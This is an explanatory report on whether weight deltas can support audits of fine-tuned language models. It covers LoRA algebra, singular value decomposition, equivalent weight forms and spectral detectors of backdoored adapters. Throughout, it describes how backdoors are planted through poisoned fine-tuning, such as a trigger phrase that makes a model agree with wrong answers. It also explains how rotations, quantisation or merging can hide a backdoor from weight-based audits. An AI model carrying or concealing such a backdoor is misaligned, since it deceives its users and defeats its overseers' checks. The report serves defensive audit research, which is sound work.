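# Whether Weight Deltas Alone Can Support Audits of Fine-Tuned Language Models

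## What is a weight delta, and what would an audit have to learn from it?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has both an original model and a modified version can subtract the original weights from the modified ones. The difference, called the weight delta, contains every change the modification made to the weights. Auditing by weight delta means trying to determine from this difference, without running the modified model, whether that model is fit to host or use. The question matters most for fine-tuned models, because people publish thousands of them, often without the training data, and a hidden fault may not show in ordinary use.

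### Weights, base models and deltas

*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) illustrates parameters, or weights, with the equation y = mx + b, where m and b determine the line. A language model has far more parameters. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by several matrices of weights and applies some fixed operations between the multiplications. The lists inside the model are called activations, and running a text through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

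Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a general-purpose base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples to prepare the model for tasks such as following instructions or drafting medical notes. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model from scratch, and outsiders can also fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people adapting these models to languages that lack good tools, and also using fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

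The suspect is the fine-tuned model under audit. For each weight matrix W, the delta is ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base). Computing it requires the weight files of both the suspect and the base model. A service that hosts fine-tunes of open-weight models can get both. When a company sells fine-tuning only through an online interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, customers and regulators have neither file and depend on the company for access.

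A full fine-tune can change every weight, so the delta has as many numbers as the model, though the changes can be small. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) worked with models of a few hundred million parameters, where an ordinary fine-tune's delta was roughly 0.1 percent of the magnitude of the base weights.

The other common form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. It leaves the base matrix W₀ untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer computes W₀x + BAx, with the second term multiplied by a constant, so the delta is ΔW = BA up to that scaling. B starts at zero, which means that training begins from an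 exact copy of the base. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, and a rank-4 adapter for it stores fewer than 100,000. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An author can also add BA into the base weights and publish the merged model, and the auditor then gets the delta back by subtraction. (Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so the stored files are a poor thing to compare directly.)

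A weight delta is hard to interpret as a table of numbers, so most methods begin by breaking it up with singular value decomposition. For example, if a base matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the suspect's matrix has the rows (7, 10) and (7, 1), the delta has the rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). When the delta is multiplied by the input (0.6, 0.8), the first row gives 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 and the second gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the output is (10, 0). The input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first, gives (0, 5). Both inputs have length 1, so the delta stretches one tenfold and the other fivefold, and the two outputs are also at right angles. Every matrix has such a set of input directions, output directions and stretching factors, and the factors are called its singular values. They can be calculated by multiplying the transposed delta by the delta and taking the square roots of the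 eigenvalues. Here the product has the rows (52, 36) and (36, 73) and the eigenvalues 100 and 25, so the singular values are 10 and 5.

Deleting the weaker direction leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). This matrix has rank 1, and a LoRA adapter could store it as the column (1, 0) times the row (6, 8). The input (0.8, −0.6) now produces zero output. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a study of image-model adapters, gives the general rule that a delta produces no output for an input at right angles to all of its input directions. So the input directions indicate what the fine-tune reacts to, and the output directions indicate what it adds to the model's activations. A direction's strength is only a rough guide to its importance, though. In one backdoored model examined in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), a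 direction that cleanly separated prompts with the secret phrase from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

### Four things an auditor may want to know

An auditor may want to know any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before: whether the model changed, what data went into the change, what the model now does, and whether that behavior is harmful.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows that the model changed, but that is of little use to an auditor because fine-tuning always moves the weights, as *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoored software agents, points out. An unusual change might mean something, but to recognize one, the auditor needs clean reference fine-tunes, which are ordinary fine-tunes of the same base that show what a normal delta looks like. The *SilentCall* experiment had an ideal reference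 that someone auditing a stranger's upload would lack, a twin of the poisoned model trained by the same recipe on the same data minus the poisoned half. The poisoned model had moved further from the base than its twin at both sizes tested.

Knowing the training data would help much more, but a model's behaviour does not always reflect the data it was trained on. Zhong and Raghunathan could check this on OLMo, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. Mathematics made up roughly 5 to 8 percent of the examples they sampled, but only 1.5 percent of the directions they extracted from the weights related to it, and the model solved only 8.5 percent of a standard set of school mathematics problems. They interpret this as a sign that the presence of data alone may not be enough to change what a model does.

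Most audits are meant to find out what the model now does, and backdoors make this difficult. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular input, called its trigger. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In an eighth of the training examples, Khilar put a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and rewarded agreement with the user instead. When a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the phrase comes first. A working backdoor fires on nearly every triggered prompt. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88 percent, as it would without the backdoor, so someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase sees nothing wrong.

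Detecting that something is wrong with a model is easier than identifying what it is. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and asked which one was poisoned. It chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been in the data from the start, and in 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning, which could be the result of guessing. Given pairs of LoRA adapters, one harmless and one with a malicious persona, it picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. It never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model would do.

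An auditor cannot tell from a weight delta alone whether a behaviour is harmful. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of adapters with secret personas. One of them makes the model bring up NBA basketball if and only if the message opens with a certain code. This hidden, triggered behaviour is harmless, but an adapter that made the model bring up links to malicious websites instead might look much the same in the weights. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs facts from outside the file, such as what the publisher promised and who will use the model.

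Models like these are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can score an audit against it. They are simpler than most models an auditor would meet. Goel and colleagues note that real-world fine-tunes often change many behaviours at once, whereas each of theirs changes one.

Two numbers recur in the scoring. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 9, 7 and 4, and two clean ones score 5 and 2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.83. An auditor who flags everything above 6 catches two of the three backdoored models with no false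 positives. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models.

A detector with a high AUC can therefore still flag many clean models at a threshold that catches most backdoored ones. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to detect backdoors from the raw weights of toy networks with about 2,000 parameters. On the type of backdoor it handled best, its AUC was 0.93, but at the threshold that caught 94 percent of the backdoored networks, it also flagged one clean network in five.

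### What "alone" means

Methods that use weights differ in what else they use, and above all in whether the suspect has to run.

| Kind of check | What the auditor runs | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only audit | Nothing, or only the base or another trusted model | The delta, or the suspect's raw weights |
| Weight-derived check | The suspect, or a modified copy of it | Internal states or answers, with the help of something taken from the delta |
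| Activation difference | Suspect and base, on the same text | The gap between their internal states |
| Behavioural test | The suspect | Its outputs to chosen prompts |

The Turing Institute experiment is about as strict as a weight-only audit gets, because GPT-6 Astra could read files but not execute code. Khilar's method is also weight-only, since it never runs the suspect model, but it needs many forward passes of the base model. A delta acts on activations, so measuring how strongly it acts on a given token requires knowing that token's activation when it reaches the layer. Khilar measures these activations in the base model for every token in the vocabulary, after five neutral sentence openings. This takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every later suspect. *LoRAcle*, a published weight reader, also avoids running the suspect. It feeds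 a compressed delta into the base model's activations, and the base model then answers questions about the delta.

*Watch the Weights* describes a method that requires running the suspect model. Zhong and Raghunathan take directions from the delta and check whether the suspect's activations align with them on real prompts. They say the method cannot find a backdoor in the model before text containing the trigger passes through it. Goel and colleagues run a modified copy of the suspect, attaching an extra adapter and asking the combined model what it learned. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare weight methods with two that also run the model. One averages activation differences over ordinary text, and the other lists the words whose probability the fine-tune has raised most. They found that disguises that defeat the weight methods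 can leave the other two working, and vice versa.

### The case for looking at weights

The strongest reason is that the auditor doesn't know the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length, too many to try. A search can be guided, and Khilar cites a scanner that runs the suspect model and finds most of a set of backdoored models. But any such search needs a starting point, whereas the whole delta is available from the beginning.

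Lack of access to the training data is another reason to examine the weights. Methods that study activations can only find what the auditor's sample of text brings out, and backdoors are designed not to show up on ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark of principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of activations. It scored 0.695 out of 1 when half the texts contained the target concept, but only 0.038 when one in a hundred did.

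Compute also matters to anyone with many models to check. A detector that only does arithmetic on a 35-megabyte adapter can check many models, and work on the base model needs doing only once. Some weight-only methods need far more compute. For example, a frontier model that processes weights as text uses a great many tokens even on a tiny network.

The last argument for auditing weights alone is that it is safer. Running a suspect model risks misbehavior on an input nobody has thought of, which is more serious when the model can use tools or reach a network. Reading its weights carries no such risk. A method that needs the suspect's activations loses this advantage because it has to run the model, so it is important to distinguish weight-only checks from weight-derived ones.

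### Why the answer can be in the weights and still out of reach

Adding the delta to the base model's weights gives the suspect model's weights. Together with the architecture, these determine its output probabilities for every possible input, so no information about its behavior is missing. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that adapter weights in principle already encode what the adapter does, so it may be possible to read this directly from them. However, an auditor may not be able to extract information even when the weights contain it.

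Part of the difficulty is that a layer's weight delta does not by itself determine how the layer's output changes. Let x be the input that reaches a layer in the base model and x′ the input that reaches the same layer in the suspect model. The outputs of the two weight matrices then differ by ΔWx′ + W(base)(x′ − x). The first term is the delta's direct effect, and the second comes from changes in earlier layers. Finding x′ exactly requires computing the suspect's earlier layers, which amounts to running the model. Weight-only methods either use x in place of x′ and accept the error, or look for statistical traces that tend to accompany a backdoor.

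Kabra and colleagues gave a language model all the weights of a one-layer network and trained it to predict the network's outputs. When it had to work through a whole block of the network at once, accuracy stuck at 45 percent, a level it could reach without using the block's weights. When ordinary code handled the non-linear steps and chained the multiplications together, accuracy on new networks rose to 99 percent. The language model had the weights all along but couldn't do the full computation without help. Supplying that help, however, comes very close to running the model being audited.

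Triggers may be even harder to learn from a weight delta. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a short program that prints "yes" only if its input, passed through the cryptographic function SHA-256, matches a stored value. The code shows that "yes" is a possible output, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Their results fit this comparison. Their method named the hidden topics of new adapters very well, scoring 4.76 out of 5 on one model, but when they retrained it to report the triggers, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They acknowledge that their explanation is partly speculative. It also somewhat overstates how hard these triggers were to find, since they were three-digit codes and anyone who knew the format could have tried all thousand by running the model.

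In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for two simple kinds of classifier built on random features, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with the model's full description and training data. The proof assumes that certain standard problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as experts believe. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Running the model would not help either, because an auditor with this "white-box" access can already do everything that a "black-box" auditor, who can only query the model, can do, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the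 same definition of white-box undetectability to larger systems.

These proofs assume an attacker who deliberately constructs the weights or the randomness. Most people who plant a backdoor in a language model will do it by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and in that case the theory may favour the auditor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can install only triggers that a learning algorithm can learn, so it could not install one as well hidden as a SHA-256 input. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect that poisoned data would leave detectable traces. Experiments are needed to determine how much of such a trace an auditor can recover from a real delta.

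## How do size and equivalent forms get in the way of reading a delta?

To recover anything from a delta, an auditor must first convert it into a form that a detector can process. A large model's delta has billions of numbers. Many of them also depend on details that don't affect behaviour, such as the order in which the model stores its internal units, so two deltas can look very different but have the same effect.

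### The arithmetic of size

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with about seven billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, and so does its full delta. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix stores 4,096 × 16 numbers in each of B and A, 131,072 in total, which is 128 times fewer. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Each layer has four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and three 4,096 by 11,008 feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. The full delta for all these matrices has about 6.5 billion numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for all of them has about 40 million.

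Even 40 million inputs is a lot for a detector that has to learn from examples. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it needs at least as many weights as inputs. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* that such classifiers often have more than a billion parameters, and they had 14,000 models to learn from. They instead learn a small set of input vectors, multiply each by one of the suspect model's weight matrices, and classify the model from the compressed products. Training takes under ten minutes on a small graphics processor. The method is still weight-only, since it multiplies by a single matrix and never runs the whole model.

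### One adapter, many pairs of matrices

Adapters are smaller, but many different pairs of B and A have the same product. If R is any invertible matrix with r rows and columns, then (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The rank-1 delta from the earlier example is the column (1, 0) times the row (6, 8). With R = 2 it becomes (2, 0) times (3, 4), and with R = −1 it becomes (−1, 0) times (−6, −8). In the last case every non-zero number in the file has changed sign, so comparing the files directly would make the two adapters look like exact opposites even though they do the same thing. At rank 16, R has 256 entries that can vary for each adapted matrix. LoRA training starts A at random values, so even two runs on the same data will usually end with different factors.

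In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict an adapter's properties from its weights, and compared five ways of handling the ambiguity. The simplest is to ignore it and use all the entries of B and A as input. Multiplying out BA removes the ambiguity but brings back 16.8 million numbers per matrix. Singular values alone are compact and do not depend on R, but they are the same for a delta and its negative. Rotating every adapter to match a template undoes rotations, but not stretches like R = 2.

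The fifth way is a network called GL-net. It learns two matrices, Φ and Ψ, and computes ΦB and AΨᵀ, which shortens the long side of each factor from thousands of entries to about 32. Multiplying the results gives ΦBAΨᵀ, a matrix of about 32 by 32. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A does not change this matrix, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. An ordinary network then makes the prediction from it, so the prediction does not depend on which equivalent pair of factors the file stores.

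The table gives the results on adapters held out from the networks' training data. The two language columns come from 2,000 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, each trained on a different selection of science questions. The image columns come from 3,900 adapters that each teach an image generator one celebrity's face, and 2,046 that each teach it a few kinds of object. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

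| Input to the predictor | Adapter's accuracy on science questions (R²) | Which of 19 data sources it was trained on | Celebrity's attributes | Number of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | 0.107 | 51.6% | 72.4% | 20.9% |
| Rotated to a template | 0.965 | 55.0% | 87.2% | 35.2% |
| Singular values only | 0.983 | 55.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| BA multiplied out | 0.981 | 62.5% | 89.1% | 31.6% |
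| GL-net | 0.987 | 60.5% | 91.3% | 46.8% |

Networks that ignore the ambiguity fail to predict accuracy, and any of the four remedies fixes this. But singular values, which contain no information about direction, predict accuracy almost as well as GL-net does. The language adapters had randomly varied training settings, so the networks may largely be measuring how hard each adapter was trained. Identifying the data sources is closer to what an auditor wants, and the best result on that task was 62.5 percent.

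Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity before any network sees the adapter. Their method, W2T, converts each adapter to the singular value decomposition of BA, which depends only on the product. It never has to build the large matrix:

1. QR decomposition splits B into Q₁T₁, where the columns of Q₁ have length 1 and are at right angles, and T₁ is a small r by r matrix.
2. The same operation splits the transpose of A into Q₂T₂.
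3. BA is then Q₁(T₁T₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ, and the middle part, M, is only r by r.
4. Singular value decomposition of M gives the singular values of the whole delta. Multiplying M's output directions by Q₁ and its input directions by Q₂ gives the delta's own directions.

For the pair (2, 0) and (3, 4), the first two steps give the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with lengths 2 and 5, so M is 2 × 5 = 10. The pair (1, 0) and (6, 8) gives the same unit vectors with lengths 1 and 10, so M is again 10. The pair with reversed signs also gives 10, but both unit vectors point the other way, so W2T uses a fixed rule to choose the signs. In Han and colleagues' test, the procedure took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full matrix.

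A Transformer, the type of network that language models use, then takes the directions and their strengths as input. On adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, W2T predicted accuracy on easy science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 1.29 for a network that used the raw factors. Han and colleagues then used the same trained W2T network to search 1,296 adapters for ones that shared a task with a given adapter. On a ranking score with a maximum of 100, it got 99 for harder science questions but 25 for school mathematics, where comparing the raw files got 33. Their hardest test used 20,000 adapters, each trained on one short text, and involved identifying the emotions that text expressed. W2T's AUC was 0.61, while GL-net and the raw-factor network were slightly below chance.

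So the factor ambiguity can be solved for adapters with very little computation. Differences in rank are also manageable. GL-net, trained only on rank 4, worked well up to rank 32, and *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) padded smaller adapters so that one network could take in two ranks. It is less clear how much a detector can learn once these obstacles are gone, since none of the three studies tested for backdoors or harmful behaviour.

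### Rearranged units and rotated heads

The model's own weights have equivalent forms too. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, −x). The output is 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second, so an input of 1 gives 6 and an input of −1 gives 5. Storing the two units in the opposite order changes the first layer's weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the second layer's from (3, 5) to (5, 3), but every input still gives the same output. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones produces a large delta, (−3, 3) in the first layer and (2, −2) in the second, even though the network's behaviour has not changed.

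Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe the equivalent forms of a language model. The hidden units of a feed-forward block can be reordered, and so can attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's value and output matrices act only through their product, so replacing them with W(value)M and M⁻¹W(output), for any invertible M, does not change the head's output. The same algebra applies to the LoRA factors. The query and key matrices, which determine how much attention one token pays to another, have a similar freedom, but many models restrict it by rotating pairs of coordinates according to each token's position in the text. As *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, a rotation of queries and keys must then stay within those pairs. One can also rotate the coordinates of the activations that pass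 between layers, provided every matrix that reads or writes them is adjusted to match.

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely moves a model from one of these forms to another, because it starts from the base model's weights and takes small steps. Halfway along the straight line between the two versions of the tiny network, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (4, 4). That network outputs 4 instead of 6 for an input of 1, and 0 instead of 5 for an input of −1, so training along this line would have to make the model much worse before it got better. Changes like M can happen gradually without any loss of quality, but plain gradient descent does not push the weights in directions that leave the error unchanged.

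Horwitz and colleagues measured how much a shared starting point helps. They trained 500 small image classifiers from a common start and 500 from separate random starts, each on 25 of 50 possible categories. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the weights which categories each model had learned. It scored 0.844 on the models with a common start and 0.502, or chance, on the others. A single pass of shared training was enough to produce this gap. Adding models from a second starting point to the linear classifier's training set lowered its score on models from the first starting point to 0.752.

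This helps a hosting service, because many published models descend from a few bases. Horwitz and colleagues analysed about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that 20 families covered half. But they counted only models with information about their pre-training, and an auditor may well have to deal with models without it.

### When subtraction fails

Everything so far assumes that the auditor has the right base. If the auditor subtracts the wrong one, the result is the true delta plus the entire difference between the two bases. If the true delta is 0.1 percent of the size of the weights, as in Khilar's small models, and the bases differ by 1 percent, the error is ten times as large as the true delta. This mistake is easy to make because developers often train a model in several stages and publish each one. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement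 Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and usually comes later, left 68.5 to 96 percent unchanged. An auditor who wants to examine reinforcement learning but subtracts the model from before supervised fine-tuning will therefore mostly see the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

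Rounding also makes a delta harder to read. Many open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can hold are about 0.00012 apart, while a 0.1 percent change is only 0.00002. When an author merges an adapter into such weights, many of the small changes disappear and others get rounded up to a full step. Subtraction still gives the correct difference between the stored weights, but that difference is no longer exactly BA and usually no longer has low rank. Quantisation, which stores weights in even fewer bits, causes larger rounding errors. A 4-bit format allows just 16 values before scaling, so subtracting the original base from a 4-bit suspect may give mostly rounding error. Quantising the base in the same way first helps, if the auditor knows how the author did it.

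Some quantisation methods also use the equivalent forms. *GaugeQuant* rotates the value and output matrices of attention heads because rounding damages the rotated weights less. Subtracting the base from such a model gives an enormous delta with an innocent explanation, though a model's author could also rotate the weights deliberately as a disguise. For this kind of change, the auditor can compare the products of the value and output matrices, which the rotation does not affect. Li and Shen use these products to match the heads of two models. Feed-forward units have no such product, because a non-linear step separates their two layers, so the auditor has to pair them one by one.

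Merging several fine-tunes into one model also makes the delta harder to read, because it becomes a weighted sum of the individual deltas. An auditor cannot recover the parts from the sum alone, just as 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. W2T does not cover merged or combined adapters. If the fine-tune's author removed layers or changed the width of the matrices, entry-by-entry subtraction may not be possible.

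### What compression can lose in a full fine-tune

A full fine-tune has no thin factors, so its delta stays at billions of numbers unless the auditor compresses it. The usual method is truncation, which keeps the k strongest singular directions and discards the rest. No other matrix of rank k is closer to the original in total squared difference. *Delta-SVD* (2025), a study of image models, measures how much of a delta survives by its energy, the share of the summed squared singular values that remains. For a delta with singular values 10 and 5, dropping the weaker direction leaves 100/125, or 80 percent.

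The number of directions an auditor needs varies widely. In the vision models that *Model Merging* (2026) examined, keeping 3 percent of the directions reduced accuracy by only 1.5 percent. Language models trained further on large amounts of text are much harder to compress. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after Llama-2-7B was trained further on code, capturing 90 percent of the variance took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has, and the number grew with more data. *Diffract* (2026) tested how well such models performed after truncation. A model with 1 billion parameters lost about a tenth of its score on school mathematics when 30 percent of the delta was removed. One with 7 billion could lose half its directions with no measurable harm, and one with 13 billion could lose 70 percent. Even so, keeping 30 percent of the directions in a matrix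 4,096 wide leaves an auditor with more than 1,200 to examine.

A good test score does not prove that truncation has kept everything, either. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fully fine-tuned three small language models on tasks where an unreliable shortcut was available. In one task, comments that mentioned certain social groups were more often labelled toxic, so a model could learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. When they kept only the strongest 5 to 20 percent of directions, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but the gap between cases where the shortcut works and cases where it fails shrank by 23 to 68 percent. Sun and Troitskii wanted to remove the shortcut, but for an auditor this result is a concern, because the compressed version had partly lost a behaviour that the model really had. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the model moving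 back towards its base. Unwanted behaviour is not always in the weak directions, though. In another test, a marker in the text always indicated the right answer, so the model learned only the marker, and truncation could remove it only by undoing the whole fine-tune.

Results on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. It leaves most weights unchanged, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that its deltas had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. A matrix of mostly zeros can still have full rank. For example, one with 4,096 ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has 4,096 equally strong directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), however, studies models that keep only the strongest direction in each delta matrix, scaled up to the size of the original delta. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*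 (2026) cites a finding that such a model reasons about as well as the fully trained one. Both results can be true because rank counts every direction, however weak. But a reasoning test would not show whether dropping the other directions had removed a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

Mixture-of-experts models make compression harder still, because each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for any token. The version of *LoRAcle* for a model with 30 billion parameters handles 128 experts per layer. It uses Gram matrices, which are the transposed delta times the delta (or the reverse order, for output directions). For a layer's input directions, each Gram matrix is only as large as the model's width, here 2,048 by 2,048, and the sum over all experts equals the Gram matrix of their deltas stacked into one tall matrix. Averaging the deltas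 instead can cancel out changes. If one expert's delta is the exact negative of another's, their average is zero, but their Gram matrices are identical and add up. The documentation says that averaging weakens the signal about a hundredfold.

*LoRAcle* then keeps the 16 strongest directions for each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers, about 11 million numbers. The sum no longer shows which expert changed. Rank-16 adapters on 128 experts can produce up to 2,048 directions, so a change confined to one rarely used expert could easily fall outside the top 16. An input-side Gram matrix also omits what the delta outputs. For example, a delta with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has the same Gram matrix as one with those rows swapped. For full fine-tunes, the documentation recommends first cutting each delta to rank 16, but *LoRAcle* was trained only on adapters, and 16 directions would hold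 far less than 90 percent of a delta like the one from code training.

Size is therefore still an obstacle for full fine-tunes, but no longer for adapters. One possible way around this is to learn which directions to keep, based on how much they help with the prediction rather than how strong they are. GL-net could do this for a full delta by replacing its small matrix ΦBAΨᵀ with ΦΔWΨᵀ. This would require many labelled full fine-tunes, and the detector might still discard traces of behaviours missing from its training examples.

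## Can simple statistics of the delta separate backdoored fine-tunes from clean ones?

A detector can reduce each delta to a few numbers that don't depend on direction, such as its overall size and how evenly its strength is spread, rather than learning which directions to keep. If backdoors reliably shift those numbers, a hosting service could screen an adapter in about a second. Several groups report near-perfect results with this approach or a similar one. Most of their tests don't establish whether the detector responds to the backdoor or to some other difference in how the researchers trained the models.

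### From a matrix to a handful of numbers

The usual procedure decomposes the delta of each matrix and keeps only the singular values. Suppose one delta has the singular values (8, 1, 1, 1) and another has (4, 4, 4, 4). Writing σ₁ for the largest value and p for each value's share of their sum, the common statistics are:

| Statistic | Formula | (8, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √Σσ² | 8.19 | 8 |
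| Energy share of the top direction | σ₁²/Σσ² | 95.5% | 25% |
| The same share without squaring | σ₁/Σσ | 72.7% | 25% |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Stable rank | Σσ²/σ₁² | 1.05 | 4 |

The two deltas are almost the same size, so the norm barely distinguishes them. The other statistics show that the first delta is concentrated mainly in one direction, while the second is spread equally across four. The stable rank is one divided by the energy share, so it adds no information to that share. Doubling every singular value doubles the norm but leaves the other four statistics unchanged. This matters because longer training or a higher learning rate (larger training steps) tends to make a delta bigger whether or not it contains a backdoor.

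Some detectors add kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme entries account for much of the change. Kurtosis depends on the individual entries, not only on the singular values. For example, a 4×4 matrix with 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere can have the same singular values as one whose entries are all 2 or −2, but the first has higher kurtosis.

The auditor then compares the suspect with clean reference fine-tunes. If their norms average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a suspect with a norm of 11 has a z-score of 2.5, meaning it is 2.5 standard deviations above average. A logistic regression multiplies each statistic's z-score by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and converts s into a probability that the suspect is backdoored, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The auditor flags any suspect whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

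### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, applied this procedure to Llama-3.2-3B. They collected 400 clean adapters, trained on eight standard datasets that include general instructions, mathematics and code, and 100 poisoned adapters. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to a rare token. For example, the model might output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". The other half respond to a particular phrase or pattern. The trigger appears in 1, 3 or 5 percent of the poisoned adapters' training examples.

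The first version of the detector summed the deltas of the query, key, value and output matrices at layer 21 and computed five statistics from the result: the largest singular value, the norm, the unsquared top share, the entropy and the kurtosis. On a separate test set, it correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97 percent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a false positive rate under 2 percent, but one mistake in 50 is exactly 2 percent, and with so few clean adapters the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

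Opposite changes can cancel out in such a sum. The revised version computes the five statistics separately for each of the four matrices, which gives every adapter a signature of 20 numbers. It also adds two model families, Qwen and Gemma, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters each, and uses a separate classifier for each family. Each of the three classifiers labeled all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

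The explanation changed along with the score. In the first version, kurtosis and the top share received 80 percent of the classifier's weight, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took to confirm that backdoors produce concentrated, peaked deltas. In the revised version, the most informative statistic differs from family to family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also argued in the first version that at rank 32 the backdoor would blend into the noise of ordinary fine-tuning, but when they measured this, rank made little difference. A combined separability score, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Layer depth mattered much more, and the score fell to 0.07 at layer 9. The main test used only rank 16 and layer 21, so it did not cover the variety found in published adapters.

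One worked example in the first version contains figures that cannot all come from the same matrix. It lists a largest singular value of 8.5 and an unsquared top share of 0.92, so the singular values must sum to about 9.2. But it gives the norm as 12.3, and the norm cannot exceed that sum. The example may have been purely illustrative.

### PEFTGuard, which learns its own statistics

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier detector, trains a classifier on the weight delta itself rather than on statistics chosen in advance. It computes BA for the query and value matrices of every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole stack, compresses them, and a few ordinary network layers then classify the adapter as backdoored or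 clean. The size of the stack depends on the base model, so base models of different sizes need separate classifiers.

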